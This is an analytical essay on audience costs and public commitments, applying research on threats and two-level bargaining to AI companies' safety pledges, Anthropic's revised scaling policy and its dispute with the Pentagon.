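Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that the surveys describe real politics, because respondents are told about the broken threat, while a voter might never notice it in the news. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and closely studied those that looked most favorable to audience cost theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They read opinion polls, legislative speeches, newspapers and histories to find out whether anyone punished the leader because he dropped the threat, rather than because they disliked his policy, and whether the opponent had expected such punishment.

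The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed military action before the leader threatened it, then punished him for not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case. This is a hard test, because people who never wanted a war have reason to be relieved when it doesn't come. Still, if a broken threat alone loses a leader 16 or 22 points, one would expect to find at least one clear case.

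The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt's president, Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave him twelve hours to let their troops occupy positions along it. When he refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days after the United States threatened Britain's finances. Before the ultimatum, 49% of British respondents had opposed sending one and 34% had favored it. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with the way the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force, and only a hawkish minority of his own side complained that he had stopped. Eden resigned two months later because of his health, according to Snyder and Borghard, although some hawkish members of his party may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at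 the next election.

Jimmy Carter lost public support over his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. In April 1980 he warned that military action would be the next step if sanctions failed to free the American diplomats held in Tehran. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he took no further military action. By June, 74% of respondents rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But the public had been turning against him since January, before the threat, when 58% said he should have acted more strongly. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his deeds didn't match his words, though pollsters never asked about this, which weakens the evidence.

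They also reinterpret the Sino-Indian war of 1962. In a prominent account, Richard Ned Lebow had argued that Nehru was trapped by the public anger he had helped to arouse. Relying on the historian Neville Maxwell, they argue that Nehru took a hard line throughout and wasn't trapped. When he decided at the end of 1960 to move troops forward into the disputed territory, public interest in the border had died down.

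The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He examined about a dozen crises involving great powers, at least one of them a democracy, that ended without war. He found that democratic leaders tend to avoid statements that would commit them, that opponents ignore such statements, and that other factors explain the outcomes better than audience costs do.

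### Do democracies make more credible threats?

Fearon suggested that democratic leaders might face larger penalties than autocrats. If so, threats by democracies should succeed more often, and several statistical studies seemed to show that they do. Snyder and Borghard report that when Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser checked the databases behind these studies, they found that in a large share of the cases no leader had made the kind of threat the theory is about. Those cases can't count as successful threats, even if the crisis ended quietly. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Downes and Sechser compiled their own list of military threats and found no relationship between democracy and success.

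Their result undermines the claim of a democratic advantage more than the idea of audience costs. In a reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev points out that Fearon offered that advantage only as a working hypothesis, and that Fearon's model requires a penalty without specifying who imposes it. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argues that domestic groups can hold many autocrats to account too. If she is right, comparing democracies with autocracies is a poor way to detect the penalty, because leaders of both may face one.

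### Why the retreats on record may be the cheap ones

Defenders of the theory have a general answer to historians who find little punishment of leaders who back down. Suppose 100 leaders are each in a quarrel in which they could make a public threat. Fifty would lose 5 points of approval by dropping the threat, the other fifty would lose 40, and all of them know what they stand to lose.

Suppose 50 of 100 leaders would lose little by backing down from a threat, and the other 50 would lose a lot. The first group threatens freely, and 20 of them retreat when their opponents stand firm. The second group threatens only when prepared to fight, so none of them retreat. A historian who collects every broken threat will find 20, with an average penalty of 5 points, although the average penalty facing all 100 leaders was 22.5. The larger penalty is missing from the historian's record because it deterred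 leaders from making threats they were not prepared to carry out.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science because of this selection problem. They try to get around it by fitting a model of repeated disputes to the historical record and estimating how large a penalty each country's leaders face. In their model, a larger penalty makes a country more likely to start disputes, because it can then stand firm and make its opponent back down. The estimates depend on whether the model is roughly right about how leaders reason.

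Leaders also make mistakes, so large penalties should occasionally appear in the record. If two of the cautious leaders in the example misjudge their opponents and have to retreat, the historian's average rises only to about 8 points, but two of the 22 cases will be disasters. Even one disaster may be better evidence of the size of the penalty than a dozen painless retreats. Slantchev finds such a case in Trachtenberg's own material. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco. The government then accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat and, in Trachtenberg's words, "ended up paying a huge political price."

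The same caution applies to companies. A company that would lose half its engineers by dropping a limit will probably keep it, so the reversals in the news come disproportionately from companies with less to lose.

### What the selection problem does not explain

Although the selection problem can hide punishment, a cabinet that rejects a threat or carries one out because it fears voters should reveal that fear in its private discussions. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked for such fear in what leaders said privately, and they found some in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But 70% of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they knew about the missiles, so he might have faced the same danger even if he had said nothing publicly.

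A second difficulty is that most threats are vague. In a study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without specifying when, where or how they would act. Kennedy warned in September 1962 that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. In October his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, reminded colleagues that the administration had promised only to act, and suggested that surveillance and a blockade would be enough.

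Slantchev replies that leaders would not bother to be vague if they could break clear threats without penalty, so their caution is evidence that the penalty exists. He is right that Trachtenberg's argument depends on the penalty it is meant to play down. But a penalty that leaders avoid by being vague can't make their threats more believable, so it matters to an observer judging whether a particular vow will hold only if the vow is clear enough to trigger it.

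Most threats are vague, which makes the rare clear one more interesting. Snyder and Diesing found that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums were almost always already resolved to fight, and sometimes wanted a justification for attacking. Such an ultimatum still reveals resolve, because the leaders who choose to send one usually have it already, but it does not create any.

The opponent also has to see the penalty, or it gives the leader no bargaining power. Before sending missiles to Cuba, Khrushchev consulted no experts on the United States, and he went ahead despite his foreign minister Gromyko's warning that they would cause a "political explosion" there. An aide later recalled that nobody had considered that publicizing the proposed trade for American missiles in Turkey would cause Kennedy trouble at home. At Suez, Nasser did watch British opinion, and films of an antiwar rally in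 Trafalgar Square led him to drop his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He paid attention to whether the British public supported the threat, but seems not to have considered whether it would punish Eden for abandoning it.

Slantchev thinks Trachtenberg can't claim both that leaders avoid binding public commitments and that opponents ignore them. If the commitments really bind leaders, opponents would have to be "consistently and persistently dense" to ignore them, and if they don't, leaders have no reason to avoid them. But Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research that makes it more plausible that both claims are true. People tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is, and to attribute its behavior to character when domestic pressure would explain it better. A defense official may likewise attribute an AI lab chief executive's refusal to arrogance when he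 is afraid of his own staff.

Some evidence suggests that tying one's own hands can influence opponents. Post (2014), in *Strength in Signals*, compared land, naval and air shows of force and found that targets complied more often when the show tied the sender's hands, while larger sunk costs made no difference. But troops can tie a government's hands in ways unrelated to voters, so the finding supports Schelling's general idea more than it supports audience costs.

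### Keeping one's hands free

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, extends the doubt from verbal threats to all the devices that Schelling and others thought the United States used to tie its hands during the Cold War. These include alliance treaties, public commitments, running risks of accidental escalation, stationing small forces abroad whose deaths were supposed to force a response, and pretending to be irrational. Reiter argues that governments do not tie their hands in any of these ways. They prefer commitments flexible enough to let them stay out of the wrong war, because such a war, especially a nuclear one, would be so destructive. On this view, the American troops in West Berlin did not oblige a president to fight for the city.

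Reiter's explanation depends on how bad the wrong war would be. A company that locks itself into a quarrel with a government may lose a contract or, at worst, its business, and the government may lose a supplier. Because these losses are smaller, companies and government departments would probably make clear public commitments more readily than nuclear powers do, and with less care. Clear ultimatums in contract disputes are therefore probably less reliable signs of resolve than those in the crises Snyder and Diesing studied.

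### When to expect a penalty

The evidence for a penalty is strongest when the following conditions hold. The last concerns whether the penalty gives the leader any bargaining power.

- The commitment is explicit about what the leader will do and when, so that a retreat is obvious.
- The audience learns of the retreat. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that a public without a free press has no reliable way to do so.
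- The audience wanted the leader to hold firm, or had no settled opinion. People who disliked the position in the first place tend to welcome its abandonment.
- Members of the audience are able and willing to act together against the leader, which Weeks counts among the main sources of audience costs.
- The leader has no believable excuse, such as new information or a change in the other side's conduct.
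- The opponent knows about the penalty and takes it into account.

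## What companies and officials pay for reversing themselves

Nearly all the evidence on audience costs concerns presidents and prime ministers. Fearon's model requires only that somebody punishes a retreat, and a company has several groups that could. But voters can end a leader's career in a single election, while customers leave one at a time and for many reasons. Staff, investors and business partners each see a different part of the company, and a reversal that angers one group may please another.

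| Group | What it can observe | What it can do | When it may prefer a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Published terms and news reports | Cancel, quickly for a phone app and slowly for software they have built on | The limit gets in the way of their own work |
| Staff | Internal plans and actual practice | Resign, leak or join a rival | They own shares, or think the limit pointless |
| Investors | Revenue, forecasts and company filings | Sell, withhold new money or press the board | The limit costs more in sales than it brings in |
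| Partners, such as cloud providers | Contract terms and private correspondence | End the contract, or sue if the promise is in it | The quarrel endangers their own government business |

Customers are the most numerous of these groups and usually the worst informed. If a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, no customer would notice, but staff would, and they could tell others. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, employees could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that it and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (Fortune, 2026). One resignation does little harm to a large company, but a chief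 executive who expects a hundred has a reason to keep the company's promises.

### Taking a stand can pay

A public stand looks like a sacrifice because it offends somebody. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Consuming Values* (2026) summarizes a study by the economists Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell of how such stands affect sales. They collected 116 prominent cases in which a company took a position on a controversial issue, such as racial justice or reproductive rights, and tracked spending at each company through a payment card network that handles about 20% of US consumer spending. They used thousands of other firms as a benchmark to estimate what sales would have been without the stand.

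One company's public stand raised its revenue by about 3% in the following month. A quarter of surveyed consumers had heard about the stand. Among people who had made political donations, those who agreed with the company spent about 19% more there, while those who disagreed spent about 12% less. The effects faded but were still detectable a year later.

If all customers behaved like these donors, taking a stand would pay off whenever more than about 39% of sales came from people who agreed with it, because 39% of 19 roughly equals 61% of 12. Most customers probably care less about politics than donors do, so the real figure may differ. Companies also tend to take positions that their customers and employees already hold. The companies that saw the 3% gain therefore had reason to expect it, and others might have lost money by saying the same thing.

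Taking a stand is weak evidence of sacrifice, because a company that did not care about the issue might have taken the same position to please its customers. Even a stand against a government can be popular. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* credits Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon with earning it public goodwill. A stand that a company's own customers dislike is stronger evidence of sacrifice.

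### How customers react to a retreat

Conway and Boxell measured what happens when a company takes a stand, while Tyler Milfeld, Courtney Peters and Jennifer Tatara studied what happens when it drops one. The second study compared four responses to an online backlash: apologizing and reversing the stand, acknowledging the controversy without withdrawing support, repeating the stand, and saying nothing. Reversal did worst, as Tatara explains in DePaul University's *The high cost of retraction in brand activism*. People saw the company as more hypocritical, and those who had opposed the stand did not like the company any better. Saying nothing did about as well as repeating the stand.

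A legitimate reason for the retreat, such as employee safety, made the company seem less hypocritical but did not necessarily restore goodwill. Giving an excuse helped the president more in Levy and colleagues' survey.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of the penalty. Suppose that half of a company's sales come from people who agree with its stand and half from people who don't, and that both groups behave like the donors. The stand raises revenue by 3.5%. If the company then backs down, its supporters return to their old level of spending and its opponents stay away, which leaves revenue 6% lower than if it had said nothing. The retreat therefore costs the company 9.5% of its original revenue. This calculation assumes that attitudes in an experiment carry over to spending, but people who call a company hypocritical may keep buying from it. It also describes only the first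 month or so. As the original effect fades, the company has less to lose by retreating.

Figures from actual retreats are hard to interpret. The American retailer Target lost 10% of its store traffic after it cut back its diversity programs, according to the Strategic Management Society's *For big brands, there's no such thing as neutral*. Without a comparison with similar stores, nobody can say how much of that loss the retreat caused.

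The penalty probably also depends on what the company was known for. The Institute for Public Relations' *The Joint Effect of Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Social Responsibility* describes two experiments, with 361 and 291 American adults, in which participants tended to react more negatively when a company behaved irresponsibly in the same area where it had earlier behaved well. If that holds for AI companies, the public will react more negatively to a safety lapse by a company known for safety than to one by a rival that never mentioned it.

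People also disagree about what counts as a lapse. In a study that Board Agenda describes, consumers felt that a company was no longer the same company after it declined morally, but conservatives and liberals saw decline in opposite changes. If a company drops a limit on military use, some customers may think it has betrayed its values while others think it has corrected a mistake.

A broken promise may not look hypocritical if people believe the company meant to keep it. *Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* distinguishes hypocrisy from inconsistency caused by a lack of ability or resources. This gives a company that backs down a reason to say it could not keep its promise, whether or not that is true.

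### What voters do to officials who retaliate

An official who threatens a company can lose support by carrying out the threat as well as by dropping it. Myers, Wander and McGrath (2024), in *Electoral Costs of Political Retaliation*, tested how American voters react when a governor punishes a company for criticizing him, prompted partly by Florida's treatment of Disney. They recruited 528 people online in February 2024 and repeated the experiment with 490 more in April.

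Participants read a short newspaper report, written for the experiment, in which the largest business in a state criticized a bill that the governor planned to sign. Some read nothing about the governor's response. Others read that he had publicly condemned the company's interference. A third group read that he had also removed its tax benefits to hurt its profits, called for a statewide boycott and introduced legislation to block its future business. The researchers randomly assigned whether he belonged to the participant's own party. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote to re-elect him and how much they supported his response, both on a scale from −10 to 10.

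| | Effect on willingness to vote for him | Effect on support for his response |
|---|---|---|
| He condemned the company | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| He retaliated | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| He belonged to the participant's party | +6.8 | +5.0 |

Retaliation reduced support for the governor's conduct by as much as his belonging to the other party would have. Both Democrats and Republicans went from leaning toward re-electing a governor of their own party to leaning against him. Willingness to vote for him fell by 4.1 points in his own party and 2.2 points in the other. Myers and colleagues call the gap between the parties only suggestive because it was not statistically significant in the first round. Voters from the other party had also started at around −5, which left them less room to fall.

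This penalty is the reverse of an audience cost because it falls on an official who carries out a threat. In the small model, a rupture lowers the official's payoff by 100 and a retreat lowers it by 30, so he carries out his threat if he values removing the company's limit at 70 or more. If voters would also punish the retaliation by 40, that threshold rises to 110. The penalty makes the threat less believable beforehand, but an observer who sees the official carry it out has better evidence of his resolve.

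The governor lost nothing by condemning the company, which may help explain why officials of both parties condemn companies so readily. In 2021 the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, warned companies that had criticized a Georgia voting law of serious consequences. The same year, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren told Amazon that she would fight to break it up. An observer can learn little from either warning.

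Myers and colleagues did not include a governor who threatened the company and then backed down, so their results can't show which penalty is larger. They also told participants that the governor meant to hurt the company. Real officials usually give another reason, as the Department of War did when it cited national security. An appointed official such as a defense secretary doesn't face voters. The president can dismiss him, but may have wanted the company punished.

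### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some AI companies have changed public promises about their own conduct. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early statement of the policy's central promise, that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

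On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To keep existing safeguards. Anthropic recommends stronger ones to the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone |
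| Pausing | Pause training if a model reaches a danger threshold before the required security is in place | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Competitors | A footnote allows weaker safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Competitors' conduct is part of the main argument |
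| Future goals | Safeguards that Anthropic must have before going further | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered the old policy out of step with the anti-regulatory mood in Washington.

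Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). He writes that the old policy put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop training, so it had a strong incentive to find that no model had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure. His account points to a side effect that the models of audience costs leave out. When a company itself decides whether the condition for a promise has been met, a large penalty for breaking the promise also gives it an incentive to find that the condition hasn't been met.

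Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't believe "any frontier AI company will actually unilaterally pause" for long because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic was always going to abandon its promise to pause once the disadvantages of pausing became large enough. Anyone who took the promise as evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis overestimated the penalty for breaking it.

### The coincidence with the Pentagon's ultimatum

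Anthropic published the new policy on the same Tuesday that Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to lift the company's limits on military use. Gizmodo reported that the company told the *Wall Street Journal* the two were unrelated. A source familiar with the matter also called the change "separate and unrelated" in a CNN report that KRDO carried. These denials are weak evidence, because Anthropic would have had reason to issue them whether or not they were true.

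Other evidence better supports the claim that the policy change wasn't a concession to Hegseth. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, and many colleagues could have contradicted him if he hadn't. The new policy is a complete rewrite with new kinds of reports and procedures, which nobody could have produced in response to a meeting that day. It also didn't give Hegseth what he had asked for, which was that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

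The choice of publication date is harder to judge. Anthropic may have set it long before, or may have welcomed a week when reporters were busy with something else. General pressure from the government could also have mattered, given the company's own remark about Washington. But the timing alone is poor evidence that Anthropic gave up its pause to appease the Pentagon, especially since it let the deadline pass three days later without dropping the two limits.

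### What dropping the promise cost

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The old policy contained the exception for reckless competitors, and the board could change the policy at any time, after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Williams and Freund point out that the exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency," and that Anthropic widened it in the second version. Karnofsky says that readers easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing, and he holds the company responsible for this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any lab's safety promises.

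Anthropic changed its policy before anyone could catch it breaking the promise. It says in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead. Karnofsky explains that waiting until the last possible moment might have sent a much worse signal to other companies. This fits Fearon's model, in which backing down early does less damage than backing down late. If Anthropic had trained a model that it had itself declared too dangerous to train, its critics could have pointed to a specific act, but instead they had two versions of the policy to compare.

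Some of the reaction was favorable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would really pause. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They still warned that people might trust its new commitments less. That loss of trust would also be a penalty, because it would make the company's vows less believable in its next dispute.

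The most visible criticism came nine months later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center's charges included the dropped commitment to pause. "Quietly" seems inaccurate for that change, which was announced publicly and which Karnofsky defended at length. However, Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and probably few customers followed all the revisions.

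Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Only some of them belong to the audience that matters here, the supporters a company can lose. The signatories include safety researchers who might once have recommended Anthropic to a student looking for a job. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. Neither had any obvious support to withdraw over a weaker promise to pause.

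The statement was timed for investors, who could have acted on it at once by not buying. The share sale raised a record of more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody can know what it would have raised without the statement. But investors who believed the main charge, that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI first, might have found the shares more attractive.

The visible penalty Anthropic faced for dropping the promise was small compared with what it would have lost in a long pause. The selection problem applies here too, because Anthropic could judge beforehand how its supporters would react. The most important losses may also be invisible, such as researchers who never applied.

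### Missed and revised promises at other labs

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, broke a much more precise promise. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, and a watchdog group, The Midas Project, pointed this out. In July, while the framework was still overdue, the Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI published the framework in August. If it lost any customers, staff or investors over the missed deadline, the loss was not visible.

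It was easy to see that xAI had missed the deadline for its safety framework, but few people had chosen its products or gone to work there because of that framework, so few had a reason to leave. Anthropic had attracted customers and staff partly through its reputation for safety, so it had more to lose from a much less obvious breach.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would say so publicly. An exception in the main text weakens a promise from the start but leaves the company with less to retract later. Anthropic had a similar exception in a footnote, which protected the company less because fewer people had read it.

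Anthropic had also dropped narrower promises before 2026. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of protections, it narrowed the security standard in that set, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It recorded both changes in its change log, but only a reader who knew the policy well would have understood what the company had given up.

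### What makes a promise costly to drop

Three of the conditions that make a penalty likely for heads of state also apply to companies: the wording is precise, outsiders can see the breach, and an audience is able to act. A fourth condition in these cases is enforcement by contract or law.

| Promise | Wording | Who can see a breach | Who can act | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old promise to pause | Specific about pausing, but with an exception and a standard of "acceptable" risk | Mainly staff | Staff and safety-minded customers | None outside the company |
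| xAI's promise of a framework within three months | Exact | Everyone | Few people who cared | None |
| A safety framework required by California law | The company's own | Staff, and the state if it investigates | The state attorney general | Fines |
| A limit written into a customer's contract | Whatever the two sides agreed | Often the customer | The customer | Termination or damages |

The wording of Anthropic's old promise let the company decide which risks were acceptable. Even a precise promise is of little use if only the company can tell when it has been broken. Independent reviewers can help if they are free to publish what they find. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must submit its risk reports to such reviewers only when the reports cover highly capable models and the company has withheld important information from the public.

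An audience must also be able to withdraw something a company needs. A thousand signatures from people who never bought the product put less pressure on a company than the resignation of a team it can't replace. If a company doesn't depend on the people who care about a promise, breaking it does the company little harm, even when the breach is obvious.

Contracts and laws can penalize a reversal even if no one is angry about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law deters secretly breaking a promise more than openly replacing it. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with such laws, so an outsider has to check which of the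 two contains a given promise. A limit in a customer's contract is harder to change, because the company needs the customer's consent.

The same test applies to governments. A department's ultimatum can be as precise and visible as xAI's deadline, but nobody can sue an official for failing to carry out a threat. A department's promises in a signed contract are easier to enforce, although the US government can usually end its contracts for its own convenience.

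## Bargaining with people at home to satisfy

The staff, investors and partners who can punish a company for breaking a promise can sometimes also stop it from making a deal. Officials have people to satisfy too, including a president, legislators and judges. That makes a dispute between a company and a government a two-level game.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) introduced the idea with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The United States wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy, and the Germans wanted the Americans to curb their oil imports. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt resisted in public and then gave way. He had privately wanted the stimulus, but his finance ministry, coalition partners and central bank opposed it. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed." Some American negotiators also invited foreign governments to press Washington harder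 on oil. These leaders' public resistance was a misleading guide to what they wanted.

### Win-sets and ratifiers

In Putnam's account, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then ratifiers on each side accept or reject it. A ratifier is any person or body whose consent the deal needs, whether or not a rule requires it. The US Senate ratifies treaties by voting. A labor union has no vote on the terms of its government's loan from the International Monetary Fund, but it can make them fail by refusing to cooperate with the spending cuts they require.

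A side's win-set is all the deals its ratifiers would accept. Both sides have to approve the same text, so they can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Ratifiers choose between the proposed deal and no deal, so a win-set is larger when a breakdown would hurt them more. Putnam expects families with two wage earners to be more willing to strike than families with one. At an AI lab, engineers with offers from rival companies lose little if a government contract falls through, while the people who sell to the government may lose their jobs. The deals management can sign depend partly on which group's departure would hurt the lab more.

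Voting rules also affect the win-set, since fewer deals can win two-thirds of the votes than a simple majority. Publicity often shrinks the win-set by drawing in people who wouldn't suffer if the talks failed. Putnam thinks publicity reduced both sides' flexibility in the Panama Canal negotiations.

Disagreement within one side can make a deal easier to reach. To adapt Putnam's example, suppose a government will let a lab keep its limit on surveillance or its limit on autonomous weapons, but not both. Of the lab's staff, 45% would rather lose the contract than give up the surveillance limit, 45% feel the same about the weapons limit, and 10% would accept either deal. Either deal would then have 55% support. If 90% insisted on the surveillance limit, only the deal that kept it would pass.

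A negotiator can also enlarge the other side's win-set by offering something its ratifiers want. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal treaty through the Senate. Putnam points out that whom a concession wins over matters more than its total value. Extra money for a lab won't persuade engineers who object to autonomous weapons, but a clause requiring a person to approve each strike might, even if the government gives up very little by agreeing to it.

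### Refusing a deal and failing to deliver one

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a negotiator breaks an agreement because doing so suits him, from involuntary defection, when he cannot get his own side to accept it. Involuntary defection occurred after the Kennedy Round of trade talks, when American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of calculating certain import duties, and Congress refused to ratify the change. Fear of such a failure can prevent a deal. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that President Reagan could carry out a promise to cut the budget deficit, even if he made it sincerely.

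Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a negotiator backed out by choice or because his ratifiers refused the deal, and a negotiator who has changed his mind has a reason to blame his ratifiers. A leader can also block a deal that his ratifiers would accept. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favored the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. President Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

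The same refusal by an AI lab can reveal different things. If the chief executive turns down terms that his staff and board would have accepted, he reveals how much he values the limit. If he would have signed but expected half his researchers to leave, the refusal is mostly evidence about the researchers. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the Department's request suggests inability, but it doesn't mention anyone whose consent was missing, so it reads more naturally as unwillingness.

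### Why a constrained negotiator may get more

Schelling argued that a bargainer's power often comes from "a manifest inability to make concessions." Putnam restates this in terms of win-sets, the range of deals that a negotiator's own side would approve. A negotiator with a large win-set is easy to pressure, while one with a small win-set can say he would like to accept a deal but could never get it approved at home. Carter's secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that a treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. In the 1954 talks over the city of Trieste, the weak Italian government warned that it might lose the next election without a concession. A British negotiator recalled that this almost always worked.

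A deal between a company and a government can be scored from 0, where the company places no limits on the government's use of its product, to 10, where it keeps all its limits. Suppose the company would accept 3 or more and the government 6 or less. If they split the difference, they settle at 4.5. If the company first makes a public vow and its supporters won't tolerate anything below 5, the range shrinks to between 5 and 6, and the two sides settle at 5.5. But if the government makes a vow too and its maximum falls to 4, no deal is possible, although both sides wanted one.

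| Who makes a vow | Company's minimum | Government's maximum | Deal | Company's gain | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the company | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the government | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | None | 0 | 0 |

Each side's gain is how much better the deal is for it than the worst deal it would originally have accepted. A side does best when it alone makes a vow. If the other side has already made one, keeping quiet gains it 0.5, while making its own vow gains it nothing. Both therefore have a reason to go first, and if they make their vows at about the same time, both get nothing.

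In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) model negotiators who can accept less than they publicly demanded, but suffer politically at home if they do. They prove that a public demand gives a negotiator leverage when breaking it would be politically damaging. If both negotiators face similar damage, however, each does better by making a high demand whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had made one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

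The example reproduces their result if each side loses only half a point for every point the deal falls short of its demand. The company still demands 5 and the government still demands 4. If both make demands, they settle at 4.5 and each gains 1.25 instead of 1.5. A side that stayed quiet while the other made a demand would gain only 1.17, so neither wants to stay quiet. They still reach a deal, but both lose support at home.

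If the penalties are very unequal, the side with the harsher audience can end up better off. If the company loses a full point per point and the government loses a tenth of a point, they settle at about 4.9. The company then gains 1.8, more than if neither side had said anything.

Private positions are the same in every version of this example, so an observer who sees a lab and a government make contradictory vows can't conclude that no possible deal would have pleased both.

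### Evidence for and against Schelling's claim

Some of the best support comes from the European Union, whose negotiators answer to many governments. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the EU's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power this gives its negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the negotiations over the Treaty of Amsterdam, which revised the EU's founding treaties in 1997. They found that a hawkish parliament strengthened a government's negotiators, possibly more than the right to make the first proposal did. Governments did best when they had a hawkish parliament and were moderately divided, and highly divided governments did poorly.

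The Amsterdam talks produced a treaty, so evidence from them can't show how often a tight constraint prevents an agreement. In terms of the 0–10 example, the evidence covers settlements of 5.5 and 4.5 but not the case with no deal.

Across 66 legislative decisions in the EU, domestic constraints were not a particularly important bargaining resource. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses a formal model to show that the supposed advantage of hawks can backfire if voters choose leaders based on what they expect them to do next. Hawks may reject deals that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would.

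A constraint at home can also make the other side wary of a deal. If a defense department suspects that a lab's engineers will sabotage or abandon a contract, the contract is worth less to it, and it will ask for more in return. Putnam writes that a negotiator ideally convinces the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that one slightly worse for the negotiator's side will not. This is hard when the two sides know little about each other's domestic politics, which the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged.

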